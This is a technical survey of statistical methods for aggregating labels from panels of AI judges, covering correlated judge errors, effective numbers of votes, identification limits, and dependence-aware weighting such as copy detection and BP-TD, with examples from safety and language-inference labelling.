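With more than three judges, the votes contain enough information to test conditional independence. Five judges supply 31 free frequencies, and the Dawid-Skene model has only 11 unknowns. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) proposes a test of this kind for language models' labels. Such a test should easily detect a violation in the original panel. If the copies were perfect and D and E made independent errors at the fitted rate, D and E would agree on 55% of responses, but they agree on 82%.

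But the test can't show which judges share errors. Suppose the three "copies" are really separate, perfect judges, and that D and E are each 66% accurate with correlated errors. D and E are both wrong on 25% of responses, and each is wrong alone on another 9%. Every combination of votes then occurs exactly as often as in the original panel. Majority voting is now 100% accurate, and the accuracy of an equal vote after merging the three perfect judges falls to 75%.

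No statistical test on the votes can separate these two explanations, however many responses the evaluator collects. The evaluator needs outside information, such as whether the three judges run the same model. An algorithm that discounts apparent copies has to make an assumption to choose between the explanations.

Researchers who evaluate medical tests have faced this problem for decades. Some add terms to the model for dependence between tests, but they must choose a form for it. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that the wrong choice can bias the estimated sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With few tests, comparing likelihoods may not reveal which model is wrong. A US National Institutes of Health summary of their work calls it "generally nearly impossible to distinguish between competing models". *Latent Class Analysis*,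 a review of methods for evaluating schistosomiasis tests, reports that two common forms of dependence are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten or fewer tests, and most AI panels have fewer than ten judges.

This literature recommends using knowledge of how the tests work to justify assumptions about the dependence between them. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives formulas for the estimates from three tests, concludes that these estimates "have no basis" when conditional independence fails, and recommends relying on biological knowledge of what produces the test results. For AI judges, the closest equivalent is probably knowledge of their base models, training data and prompts, much of which developers don't publish.

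Independence is sometimes a reasonable assumption. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* found no convincing evidence of correlated errors between different laboratory methods. It adds that if the tests were generally positively correlated, the model would overestimate their sensitivity and specificity. Independence seems a much less reasonable assumption for language models that share training data and respond to the same surface cues.

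### What remains if errors can depend in any way

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, ask what an evaluator can learn about prevalence without any assumption about how judges' errors are related. Let p(v) be the observed frequency of a combination of votes v. Let q₁(v) be its probability among harmful responses and q₀(v) its probability among safe ones. If the prevalence of harm is θ, then

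p(v) = (1 − θ)q₀(v) + θq₁(v).

The evaluator observes only p. For any prevalence θ from 0 to 1, setting q₀ = q₁ = p satisfies the equation, because (1 − θ)p(v) + θp(v) = p(v). Every prevalence is therefore consistent with every possible set of votes, regardless of the number of judges.

In that solution q₀ = q₁, so the judges' votes are unrelated to harm, which few evaluators would believe. Chen and colleagues show that assuming judges are better than chance, for example that harmful responses receive at least as many flags as safe ones on average, doesn't narrow the range at all. Several stronger orderings don't narrow it either. These orderings all allow equality, so q₀ = q₁ still satisfies them. Requiring strictly more flags doesn't help unless the evaluator specifies how many more, because the difference could be arbitrarily small.

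The result also limits confidence intervals. Suppose a method's 95% intervals for the prevalence must be valid even if the votes are unrelated to harm. Chen and colleagues prove that when the votes are unrelated, the method's interval must cover the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time. A method that reports a narrow interval from votes alone therefore relies on an assumption for its precision.

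Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics isn't new and present it as a discipline for applied work. The estimated prevalence can be badly wrong even if the judges are useful and the Dawid-Skene model fits perfectly, which answers the possible objection that the mathematics rules out only the most extreme form of agnosticism. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 responses are harmful and 40 are harmless but contain alarming words. Every judge flags 80% of both groups and 2% of the remaining 950, with independent errors within each group. The votes then match a Dawid-Skene model with a prevalence of 5% and a specificity of 98%, although the true values are 1% and 94.8%. The model correctly separates the 50 alarming responses from the rest but treats them all as harmful. A test of fit would not detect this error, and adding more judges of this kind would only raise the probability of harm that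 the model assigns to those responses.

Trusting only unanimous verdicts isn't safe either. Chen and colleagues examined labels from GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 on 1,000 items with expert-reviewed toxicity labels. The three models unanimously passed 14.2% of the toxic items and unanimously flagged 4.3% of the non-toxic ones. Based on their individual error rates, these figures would have been about 4.5% and 0.3% if their errors had been independent. These models are old, but the independence assumption needs checking for any panel. Validation against human labels can supply minimum values for sensitivity and specificity, which put bounds on the prevalence.

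Some comparisons between systems need much weaker assumptions. If a judge has sensitivity α and specificity β, the share of responses it flags is

(1 − β) + (α + β − 1)θ.

If α and β are the same for two chatbots and add up to more than 1, the chatbot with more flags produces more harmful responses. This holds even if the evaluator doesn't know α or β and the judge's errors are correlated with those of other judges. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that with two score levels, the ranking can be identified under these conditions, but the actual rates of harm cannot. With three or more levels, such as safe, borderline and harmful, the distributions of judges' scores do not generally determine even the ranking.

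The requirement that error rates stay the same across chatbots is still hard to meet. Suppose a judge flags 12% of one chatbot's responses and 8% of another's. If the judge has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity for both, the true rates of harm are 9.3% and 4%. But if its specificity is only 90% for the first chatbot, perhaps because that chatbot's style is more alarming, the first chatbot's true rate is 2.9% and the ranking reverses.

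### Asking the same judge many times

Evaluators sometimes sample several verdicts from one judge and take the majority. This removes some random variation, but it can't reveal an error that the judge makes every time. If a judge always passes harmful answers written as academic analyses, ten samples give ten passes, as they would for a safe response.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much repeated samples add. They asked seven open-weight models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, to decide whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged every item ten times under each of three prompts. Among items with the same true label, let ρ be the correlation between two verdicts on the same item. N verdicts then carry as much information as

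N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 limits even unlimited sampling to two effective votes. On the half of the benchmark with balanced labels, the correlations were between 0.50 and 0.93, and ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

Treating one judge's repeated verdicts on the same item as independent gives misleadingly low error rates. If the judge nearly always repeats its verdict, most items have either zero or ten positive verdicts, and a model that assumes independence will overestimate the judge's accuracy. When Zhang and Martinez fitted such a model, it underestimated the judge's total error rate (the sum of its false-acceptance and false-rejection rates) in all 42 combinations of judge model, prompt and dataset, by a median of 0.31. None of the fitted model's 95% intervals for the false-acceptance rate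 contained the rate calculated from human labels.

Their alternative, a beta-binomial model, gives each item its own probability of a positive verdict, drawn from a beta distribution whose average depends on the item's true label. The ten verdicts are independent once that probability is fixed. The correlation ρ measures how much the probability varies between items with the same true label. Five verdicts per item are enough to identify the prevalence, the error rates and an unknown ρ for almost all parameter values. If ρ equals 1, no number of verdicts is enough, because every verdict on an item repeats the first.

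On the balanced data, the beta-binomial model's 95% intervals contained the false-acceptance rate in 90.5% of cases, but their average width was 0.53, compared with 0.04 for the model that assumes independence. Part of the improvement also depends on the assumed beta distribution, which is used to estimate how many unanimous verdicts are wrong from how often verdicts are mixed. If a judge is consistently wrong about one type of response and right about everything else, there may be few mixed verdicts for this estimate.

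Modelling the correlation improved the labels much less than it improved the estimated error rates. In simulations by Zhang and Martinez with ten verdicts per item, majority voting was 99.6% accurate when the verdicts were independent. At a correlation of 0.5, majority voting was 88.5% accurate and the beta-binomial model, which accounts for the correlation, was 89.7% accurate. At a correlation of 0.9, majority voting, the beta-binomial model and a single verdict were all about 86% accurate.

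Even the assumption that a judge is better than chance sometimes failed. In seven of the 42 combinations, all on the harder items and without the reference answer, the judge accepted incorrect answers at least as often as correct ones. In those cases, the beta-binomial model, which rules this out by assumption, tended to rank incorrect answers above correct ones.

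## How strongly AI judges' errors are correlated

Different models make the same mistakes much more often than they would if their errors were independent, though less reliably than one model repeats its own. Researchers measure this by running several models on items with reference labels and comparing their errors. Most measurements come from multiple-choice questions and language-inference tasks, and only a few from safety labels.

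### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim and colleagues measured how often models made the same errors on two public leaderboards. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. On Stanford's HELM, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 60% of the time on HELM. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong options, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time.

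Two models can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict even if they choose independently, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest. For example, if each chooses among three wrong options with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, they agree 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), compared with 33% if the options were equally likely. The measure also doesn't include how often two models are wrong on the same question.

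In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairs by hand. The differences between each model's ratings and the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 for typical models from different companies. This figure probably overstates the error the models share, because both models are compared with the same human rating and any quirk of the human rater affects both differences.

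Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy, called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). It is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. The observed agreement uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, so two models that lean 51–49 in opposite directions still count as fairly similar. Two judges that give definite votes on two labels and are each 90% accurate have an expected agreement of 82%. If they actually agree on 91% of items, CAPA is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. When the two accuracies are equal, as here, CAPA is the same number as the correlation between the judges' errors.

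Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On two benchmarks, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Errors in the answer key could explain some of it, because accurate models that gave the same correct answer would be marked as making the same mistake.

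### Judges favour models that resemble them

Shared errors also affect which models a judge rates highly. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without showing the judges the correct answers. They measured each judge's similarity to each model using a multiple-choice version of the same 8,707 questions. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. With the evaluated model's accuracy held constant, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65.

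For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B, at 51% to 41%.

Kim and colleagues showed how this can happen by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. A model then gets credit for every mistake it shares with the judge. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A panel has the same problem if most of its judges share an error with the model they are evaluating. Neither experiment used safety labels, but a chatbot and its judges could plausibly fail to recognise the same kind of harmful answer.

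### Nine judges and two effective votes

Kohli measured correlated errors in a panel of the kind evaluators use. It had nine judges from seven model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The judges labelled 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. For MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations. The reference label for each item was the majority choice of 100 human annotators.

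Kohli marked each judge's verdict on each item as right or wrong, then calculated the correlation (φ) between the errors of each of the 36 pairs of judges. On MNLI, the correlations ranged from 0.161 to 0.603 and averaged 0.391.

The effective number of votes converts this average into a number of independent judges, by the same formula that applies to one judge's repeated verdicts. Suppose n judges have the same error rate, so that each one's error indicator (1 for wrong, 0 for right) has the same variance σ². The variance of their average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

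[nσ² + n(n − 1)φσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)φ] / n.

The average of m independent judges has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ).

Kohli's nine judges have an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel is equivalent to m = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128 = 2.18 independent votes. Five judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to 1.95, and adding more judges without limit would raise the number only to 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

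Kohli also simulated how well majority voting would perform if the judges' errors were independent but their error rates for each true label and difficulty level stayed the same. The table compares the simulated results with the actual ones. It includes a fourth dataset, RewardBench, in which the judges chose the better of two responses.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
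| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority voting, accuracy (%) | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge, accuracy (%) | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Simulated independent voting, accuracy (%) | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Majority voting fell 22 percentage points short of the simulation on MNLI and 7 to 14 points short on the other datasets. It was clearly worse than the best single judge on three of the four datasets, although an evaluator would need reference labels to identify that judge.

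All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On 29 of the 51 they all gave the same wrong label, and on the other 22 they split between the two wrong labels. The panel was unanimous on 319 items, and those 29 wrong verdicts were 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% under independence.

For some of these shared errors, the reference label is itself contestable. Of the 51 items, 36 were in the third of the dataset on which human annotators disagreed most, and on average 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer. Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared errors, though, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

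Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the sampling temperature barely changed the result. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456, which lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94.

A much larger panel that includes newer models has about the same number of effective votes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 judges, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on the same three language-inference tasks. The panel was worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes.

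### Is model family a good guide to dependence?

Many evaluators choose judges from different companies in the hope that their errors will differ. This would have done little to reduce error correlation in Kohli's panel. The average correlation was only 0.047 higher within families than between them on MNLI, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families: Claude and Gemini (0.603), GPT-4o and Claude (0.588), and Mistral and DeepSeek (0.564).

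The small family difference is weak evidence, because the panel contained only two same-family pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta. On RewardBench the difference was 0.109. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling with 21 judge configurations, reported a larger difference, with average correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Its within-family pairs seem to include the same model with different prompts, which would widen the difference. The *SynthAVE* panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but it still outperformed each of its members.

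Kim and colleagues compare far more pairs of models, and their regressions suggest that the effect of family depends on which models are compared. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where many entries are fine-tuned versions of the same base models, two models agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and 8 points more often if they had the same base architecture. On HELM, which mostly compares large companies' own models, coming from the same company added only 2 points. Agreement on HELM was about 14 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. One of the highest agreement rates on HELM, 97%, was between two Llama models, one of which is a vision model built on a close relative of the other.

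Judges that share weights can therefore be expected to share errors, but using different brands is not enough to assume independence, particularly among the most accurate models. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the seven remaining judges gave 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the average of 2.09 for seven-judge subsets of the original nine. Li and colleagues used a different measure of diversity to compare random nine-judge panels with panels that had at most one judge per family. The median was the same on one task and about 2% higher for the one-per-family panels on the other two.

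Li and colleagues also started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and tried every way of replacing one or two of them. On the three inference tasks and a toxicity task, the best replacement raised majority-vote accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points, even though the new judges were individually less accurate than those they replaced. The panels were chosen and scored on the same items, so the gains are probably overstated. Choosing panels this way also requires reference labels.

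### What the effective number of votes leaves out

The effective number of votes can be low even when Dawid-Skene's assumption holds. The nine judges from the earlier example, with 99% specificity and 40% sensitivity, make errors that are independent given the true label. At 5% prevalence, their errors still have a correlation of 0.44 when harmful and safe responses are pooled. The formula gives them 2.0 effective votes, fewer than Kohli's panel has on MNLI, although their weighted vote catches 93% of harmful responses.

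Kohli's correlations remain among MNLI items with the same reference label. They average 0.48 for contradiction, 0.47 for entailment and about 0.34 for neutral, so conditional independence clearly fails on that dataset.

The formula also combines shared difficulty with shared bias. To separate them, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, which preserves any correlation due to difficulty and removes the rest. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty for humans explains only a small part of the original correlation.

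The formula uses only the average correlation, so it doesn't distinguish a uniformly correlated panel from one that contains a group of highly correlated judges. For example, a panel might have three copies of one model and two independent judges, all equally accurate. Three of the ten pairs have a correlation of 1 and the rest 0, so the average is 0.3 and the formula gives 2.3 votes. Giving each copy a third of a vote raises this to 3, the number of separate judges on the panel. Kohli checked for uneven correlations by dividing the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which gives the same answer as the formula if every judge has the same average correlation with the others. The result was 2.16, close to the formula's 2.18, so no judge stood out. For the panel with three copies, this check would give 1.7 instead of 2.3.

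Even with equal weights, the variance of an average doesn't determine the accuracy of a majority. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20% of items and every pair is wrong together on 4%, as independence predicts. The formula then gives 3 independent votes. The majority errs on 12% of items if the three pairs' shared errors fall on different items, but on only 4% if all three judges are wrong on the same 4%. Majority voting can be anywhere from 88% to 96% accurate with no change in the judges' accuracies or pairwise correlations.

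In Kohli's tests, Dawid-Skene and other weighting methods improved little on majority voting. This result is specific to the judges tested and doesn't establish a mathematical limit. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from a panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, which is a stronger claim than the formula supports. On SNLI, a rule that identified the best judge and followed it would have gained 6.5 points over majority voting.

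### Judges of different kinds

If language models share errors because they are built alike, a judge built differently might not share them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language-model judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 5,003 judgements from nine human-labelled datasets. The decision models return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text.

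The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%) on its 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets that used graded scales. The expected figure was 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave that wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. For the Decider's most confident errors, 86.5% of verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with an expected 47.9%.

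These cases are deliberately extreme. Across all of Jev's errors, the language models repeated its answer 19 to 34 points more often than expected on six of the sets and 9 points more often on the seventh, a collection of essays. Several human raters had labeled 72 of Jev's confident errors, and they disagreed on 62 of them, so some of the reference labels were debatable.

Rao and Callison-Burch list several possible causes of the correlated errors, including shared training data, overly literal reading, reluctance to give top grades and rating conventions missing from the instructions, but their data can't distinguish between them. The Decider is also more like the other judges than its output format suggests, because it is a fine-tuned version of the language model Qwen3.8-27B and its training code uses an OpenAI model to label synthetic examples. The developer of Jev doesn't disclose Jev's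 training data.

The overlap limited the gain from combining the two kinds of judge. Rao and Callison-Burch had a decision model judge the items it was confident about and passed the rest to one of the three language models. Even when they chose the confidence threshold on the test items, the combination never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points.

### Measurements on safety labels

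Li and colleagues made the most direct recent measurement on safety labels, using 32 judges and 1,000 online comments, each rated for toxicity by at least 50 people. The panel had 1.68 effective votes, which implies an average error correlation of about 0.58, a higher correlation than on any of their language-inference tasks. They also compared the share of judges that called each comment toxic with the share of people who did. By this measure, the 32 judges matched human opinion about as well as one or two randomly chosen people would.

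The 0.58 figure probably overstates the correlation on ordinary safety data. Li and colleagues sampled equal numbers of comments from five bands, ranging from comments that few people called toxic to comments that most people called toxic, so the sample contains many disputed comments. If 45% of raters call a comment toxic and all 32 judges flag it, every judge counts as wrong. The calculation also pools toxic and non-toxic comments, which can inflate the correlation further. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer avoided this problem by counting unanimous misses among toxic items alone, and they also found correlated errors.

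Other safety studies provide less direct evidence. *StereoTales* (2026) had 23 models rate the harmfulness of 1,580 stereotypes and found that the models typically agreed with one another more than human raters did. This could reflect shared error or less random variation. Google's Gemini and Gemma models rated harm lower than people did for almost every attribute, while several OpenAI models were close to the human ratings or slightly above them. A panel with many judges from one family would therefore be systematically lenient or strict.

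*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on chatbots' responses to adversarial attacks. It used 6,642 human-verified labels, according to *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a later benchmark of safety judges. Even the average of several judges' scores did not clearly correlate with human ratings of harm. Independent errors would partly cancel in an average, so this suggests that the judges fail on the same responses. However, averaging a few judges that barely detect harm would also produce a weak correlation, even if their errors were independent.

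## Methods that count a group of similar judges as fewer votes

If three judges nearly always make the same mistakes, an evaluator can keep all three and give each a third of a vote. Identifying such groups is hard without reference labels. Database researchers faced the same problem in the 2000s, when they tried to combine facts from websites that copied one another.

### Copy detection

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives an example in which five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. One source is right about everyone. Another is wrong about three of the five, and two more sources copy from it, so majority voting gets those three employers wrong.

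The method looks for shared wrong answers. An employer question has one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent sources seldom give the same wrong one. Let ε be the error rate, n the number of possible wrong answers and c the share of its entries that a copier copies. Two sources give the same wrong answer with probability

- ε²/n if they are independent
- cε + (1 − c)ε²/n if one copies the other.

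With the settings from Dong and colleagues' main test (ε = 0.2, c = 0.8, n = 100), each shared wrong answer multiplies the odds of copying by about 400, each shared right answer multiplies them by 1.2, and each disagreement divides them by 5. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) adds that a shared value is stronger evidence of copying when it is less likely to be true.

A shared mistake is much weaker evidence of copying when the judges give safety verdicts. With only two labels, there is one wrong answer (n = 1), so a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by 4.2 instead of 400. Dong and colleagues explicitly assume that n is greater than 1.

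To discount copiers, the method goes through the sources that gave a particular answer one at a time. The first gets a full vote. Each later source S gets

I(S) = ∏ (1 − c × P(S and S′ are dependent)),

where the product runs over the sources S′ already counted. If three sources agree, each pair has a 0.4 probability of dependence and c = 0.8, their votes are 1, 0.68 and 0.46. The total is 2.14, close to the 2.08 that Dong and colleagues get by averaging over every possible pattern of copying. The order of counting can matter, and *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), an experimental comparison, used alphabetical order because sources with tied probabilities could change places between runs.

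Identifying shared mistakes requires knowing the right answers, which the method must also estimate, so it alternates between the two. Dong and colleagues warn that a much-copied source's answers can be accepted as correct in the first round, after which the source and its copiers appear to share only correct answers. Their first round therefore allows for each shared answer being either true or false. In the employer example, this round gives a 0.87 probability of dependence to two independent sources that agree on three people's employers. That probability falls to 0.18 in the second round, once those shared answers look correct, while the probabilities for the real copiers stay close to 1.

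On a set of 100 computer-science books, majority voting among online bookstores gave the correct list of authors for 71. Discounting votes from bookstores that copied others raised this to 83, and weighting the votes by each bookstore's estimated accuracy as well raised it to 87. Weighting by accuracy alone gave 79.

Partial dependence is harder to handle than exact copying. In simulations with 25 other sources, even 1,000 exact copies of a false source couldn't overturn one true fact, but six copiers could if they copied only half of their other entries and chose the rest at random. AI judges are probably more like these partial copiers, since even models from the same family sometimes disagree. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) adds that the method can't easily detect copies of a good source, because they share few mistakes. This may do little harm to the labels, since the undetected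 copies are mostly right.

### Groups with a hidden teacher

AI judges don't usually read one another's verdicts, so a common cause explains their shared errors more naturally than copying does. In *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015) assume that each group of judges has a hidden verdict on every item, and that a judge's vote depends on the true label only through its group's hidden verdict. Given the true label, the hidden verdicts of different groups are independent of one another. Once a group's hidden verdict is fixed, the judges in that group vote independently.

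The signal of dependence is a pattern in the covariances between votes. For judges with different teachers, the covariance is a product of one number per judge, as in the three-judge formula for accuracy. Judges with the same teacher follow a similar rule with different numbers. Write rᵢⱼ for the covariance between judges i and j. If judges i, j, k and l all have different teachers, then

rᵢⱼrₖₗ = rᵢₗrₖⱼ.

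The equality rᵢⱼrₖₗ = rᵢₗrₖⱼ generally fails if judges i and j share a teacher and k and l don't. Jaffe and colleagues therefore score each pair of judges by summing |rᵢⱼrₖₗ − rᵢₗrₖⱼ| over all choices of k and l. They run a clustering algorithm that groups high-scoring pairs together, once for each possible number of groups, and keep the grouping that best fits the covariances.

An advantage of this score is that accuracy alone doesn't raise it. Two accurate independent judges have a high covariance with each other, but also higher covariances with the other judges, so the two products still match.

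Once the groups are known, the method applies a Dawid-Skene-type estimator in two stages. Within each group, it treats the teacher's verdict as the unknown truth and estimates it from the members' votes. It then treats the teachers as the judges and estimates the true labels. A group of any size therefore contributes one verdict, whose weight depends on the teacher's estimated accuracy.

Jaffe and colleagues tested the method on a public competition to detect cancer mutations, using about a hundred classifiers from different laboratories. The table gives the balanced error, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, in percent. The independence-based method is a spectral estimate refined with EM.

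| Dataset | Majority voting | Independence-based | Hidden teachers | Best single classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| S2 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| S3 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

The method that assumes independence clearly beat majority voting on all three datasets, even though groups of classifiers were strongly dependent. Modelling the groups improved results further on all three, but by less.

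A safety panel with three to nine judges may be too small for this approach. Jaffe and colleagues prove a guarantee for the score in a simplified case with equal groups, but it is informative only if there are more than three groups. In the earlier panel of three copies and two independent judges, the score is three times as high for the independent pair as for any two copies, because the votes are equally consistent with that pair sharing a teacher. Large blocs are also a problem. In simulations with 20 classifiers and a single bloc, the method stayed close to the best possible accuracy when the bloc had up to six members, but got worse as the bloc grew to ten.

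### Subtypes within each true label

Enhanced Bayesian Classifier Combination (EBCC), from Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, groups the items instead of the judges. It divides each true label into hidden subtypes and gives every judge separate error rates for each one. If η(c, m) is the share of items with label c that belong to subtype m, and θⱼ(c, m, v) is the probability that judge j votes v on them, the probability of a set of votes is

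P(v₁, …, v_K | c) = Σₘ η(c, m) ∏ⱼ θⱼ(c, m, vⱼ).

With one subtype per label, this is the Dawid-Skene model. With more subtypes, votes are independent within a subtype but correlated within a label. Suppose 80% of harmful responses are explicit and 20% are written as academic analyses, and each judge flags 95% of the explicit ones and 20% of the academic ones. Each judge then has a sensitivity of 80%. Any two judges would both miss 13% of harmful responses, compared with 4% if their misses were independent, and the correlation between their misses would be 0.56.

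EBCC therefore treats agreement among these judges as weaker evidence. If 20% of responses are harmful, each judge has 95% specificity and three judges all pass a response, a Dawid-Skene model with the correct overall error rates gives a 0.2% probability of harm. A model that includes the subtypes gives 2.9%. This estimate is much better, but the response is still labeled safe.

EBCC had the highest mean accuracy in a comparison with ten benchmark methods on 17 real crowdsourcing datasets. A small panel provides much less information for estimating the model. Three judges with two labels produce only seven free frequencies, but a model with two subtypes per label has 15 unknowns. Even with more judges, the votes may reveal a cluster of unusual items without showing whether it belongs to the harmful label or the safe one. Deciding between them requires a prior, usually one that assumes judges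 are better than chance.

### BP-TD: one vote shared among similar judges

Berti-Equille, a co-author of the 2009 work on copying, proposed a simpler correction for AI models in November 2026. The method, BP-TD, keeps the one-coin version of Dawid-Skene, in which each judge has a single accuracy, and multiplies each judge's log-likelihood by a weight between 0 and 1. Berti-Equille tested it on AI agents that answer multiple-choice questions, but the algorithm is the same for judges that assign labels:

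1. Give every judge the same starting reliability, and set each judge's weight wⱼ from one of the signals of dependence described below.
2. For each item, compute the log-probability of every possible label v, up to a constant, as Σⱼ wⱼℓⱼ(v). If judge j chose v, ℓⱼ(v) is the expected value of log rⱼ, where rⱼ is the judge's reliability. Otherwise it is the expected value of log(1 − rⱼ), minus log(V − 1), where V is the number of possible labels.
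3. Update each judge's reliability. If qᵢ(vᵢⱼ) is the current probability that judge j's vote on item i is correct, the judge's count of correct votes is α₀ + Σᵢ qᵢ(vᵢⱼ) and its count of wrong votes is β₀ + Σᵢ (1 − qᵢ(vᵢⱼ)). The starting counts α₀ and β₀ come from the prior. The new average reliability is the correct count divided by the total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the label probabilities stop changing, which usually took between 7 and 21 rounds.

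The full algorithm also moves the label probabilities only 70% of the way to their new values in each round and pulls a judge's reliability towards the reliabilities of the judges it agrees with.

On the first pass, all judges have the same reliability, so they differ only in their weights. Choosing label v instead of another label adds the same amount, κ, to v's log-probability for every judge, multiplied by that judge's weight. The log-probability of v is therefore

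constant + κ × (total weight of the judges that chose v),

where κ = E[log r] − E[log(1 − r)] + log(V − 1). If κ is positive, the label with the most weight wins, which makes the first pass exactly a weighted vote. With two labels, log(V − 1) is zero, so κ is positive only if the prior favours judges being right. A prior with α₀ = β₀ would leave every safety label tied.

The weights prevent the model from counting the same evidence several times. Suppose a judge has 80% sensitivity and specificity, so its flag multiplies the odds of harm by 4. If three exact copies all flag a response, a model that assumes independence multiplies the odds by 4³ = 64. If each copy instead has a weight of 1/3, its flag multiplies the odds by 4^(1/3), and the three flags together multiply the odds by 4, the same as one judge's flag. In general, k exact copies with a weight of 1/k each count as one judge.

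Berti-Equille describes the weights as a heuristic, not a model of how the dependence arises. A weight of 1/k is right for exact copies but too low for judges that are only partly dependent. For example, six judges with *SynthAVE*'s within-family error correlation of 0.53 are equivalent to 6/(1 + 5 × 0.53), or about 1.6, independent votes, but weights of 1/6 count them as one.

### How BP-TD finds the blocs

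Berti-Equille compares three signals for setting the weights:

- **Known base model.** Each judge's weight is 1 divided by the number of judges built on the same base model. This needs no votes at all, but assumes that the evaluator knows where each judge came from and that different base models err independently.
- **Raw agreement.** For each pair, subtract the share of items on which they disagree from the share on which they agree. A judge's weight is 1/(1 + m), where m is the number of other judges whose agreement with it reaches a threshold. This assumes that agreement above the threshold comes from dependence.
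- **Shared errors.** The method groups judges that give the same answers when the current consensus says those answers are probably wrong, and recalculates the groups in every round. This assumes that the consensus is mostly right.

Berti-Equille's 13 agents used five base models, and six of the agents were variants of Llama 3.2. Grouping the agents by base model gives each of those six a sixth of a vote and the whole panel five votes. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, grouping the agents by raw agreement with a threshold of 0.5 produced the same five groups from the answers alone.

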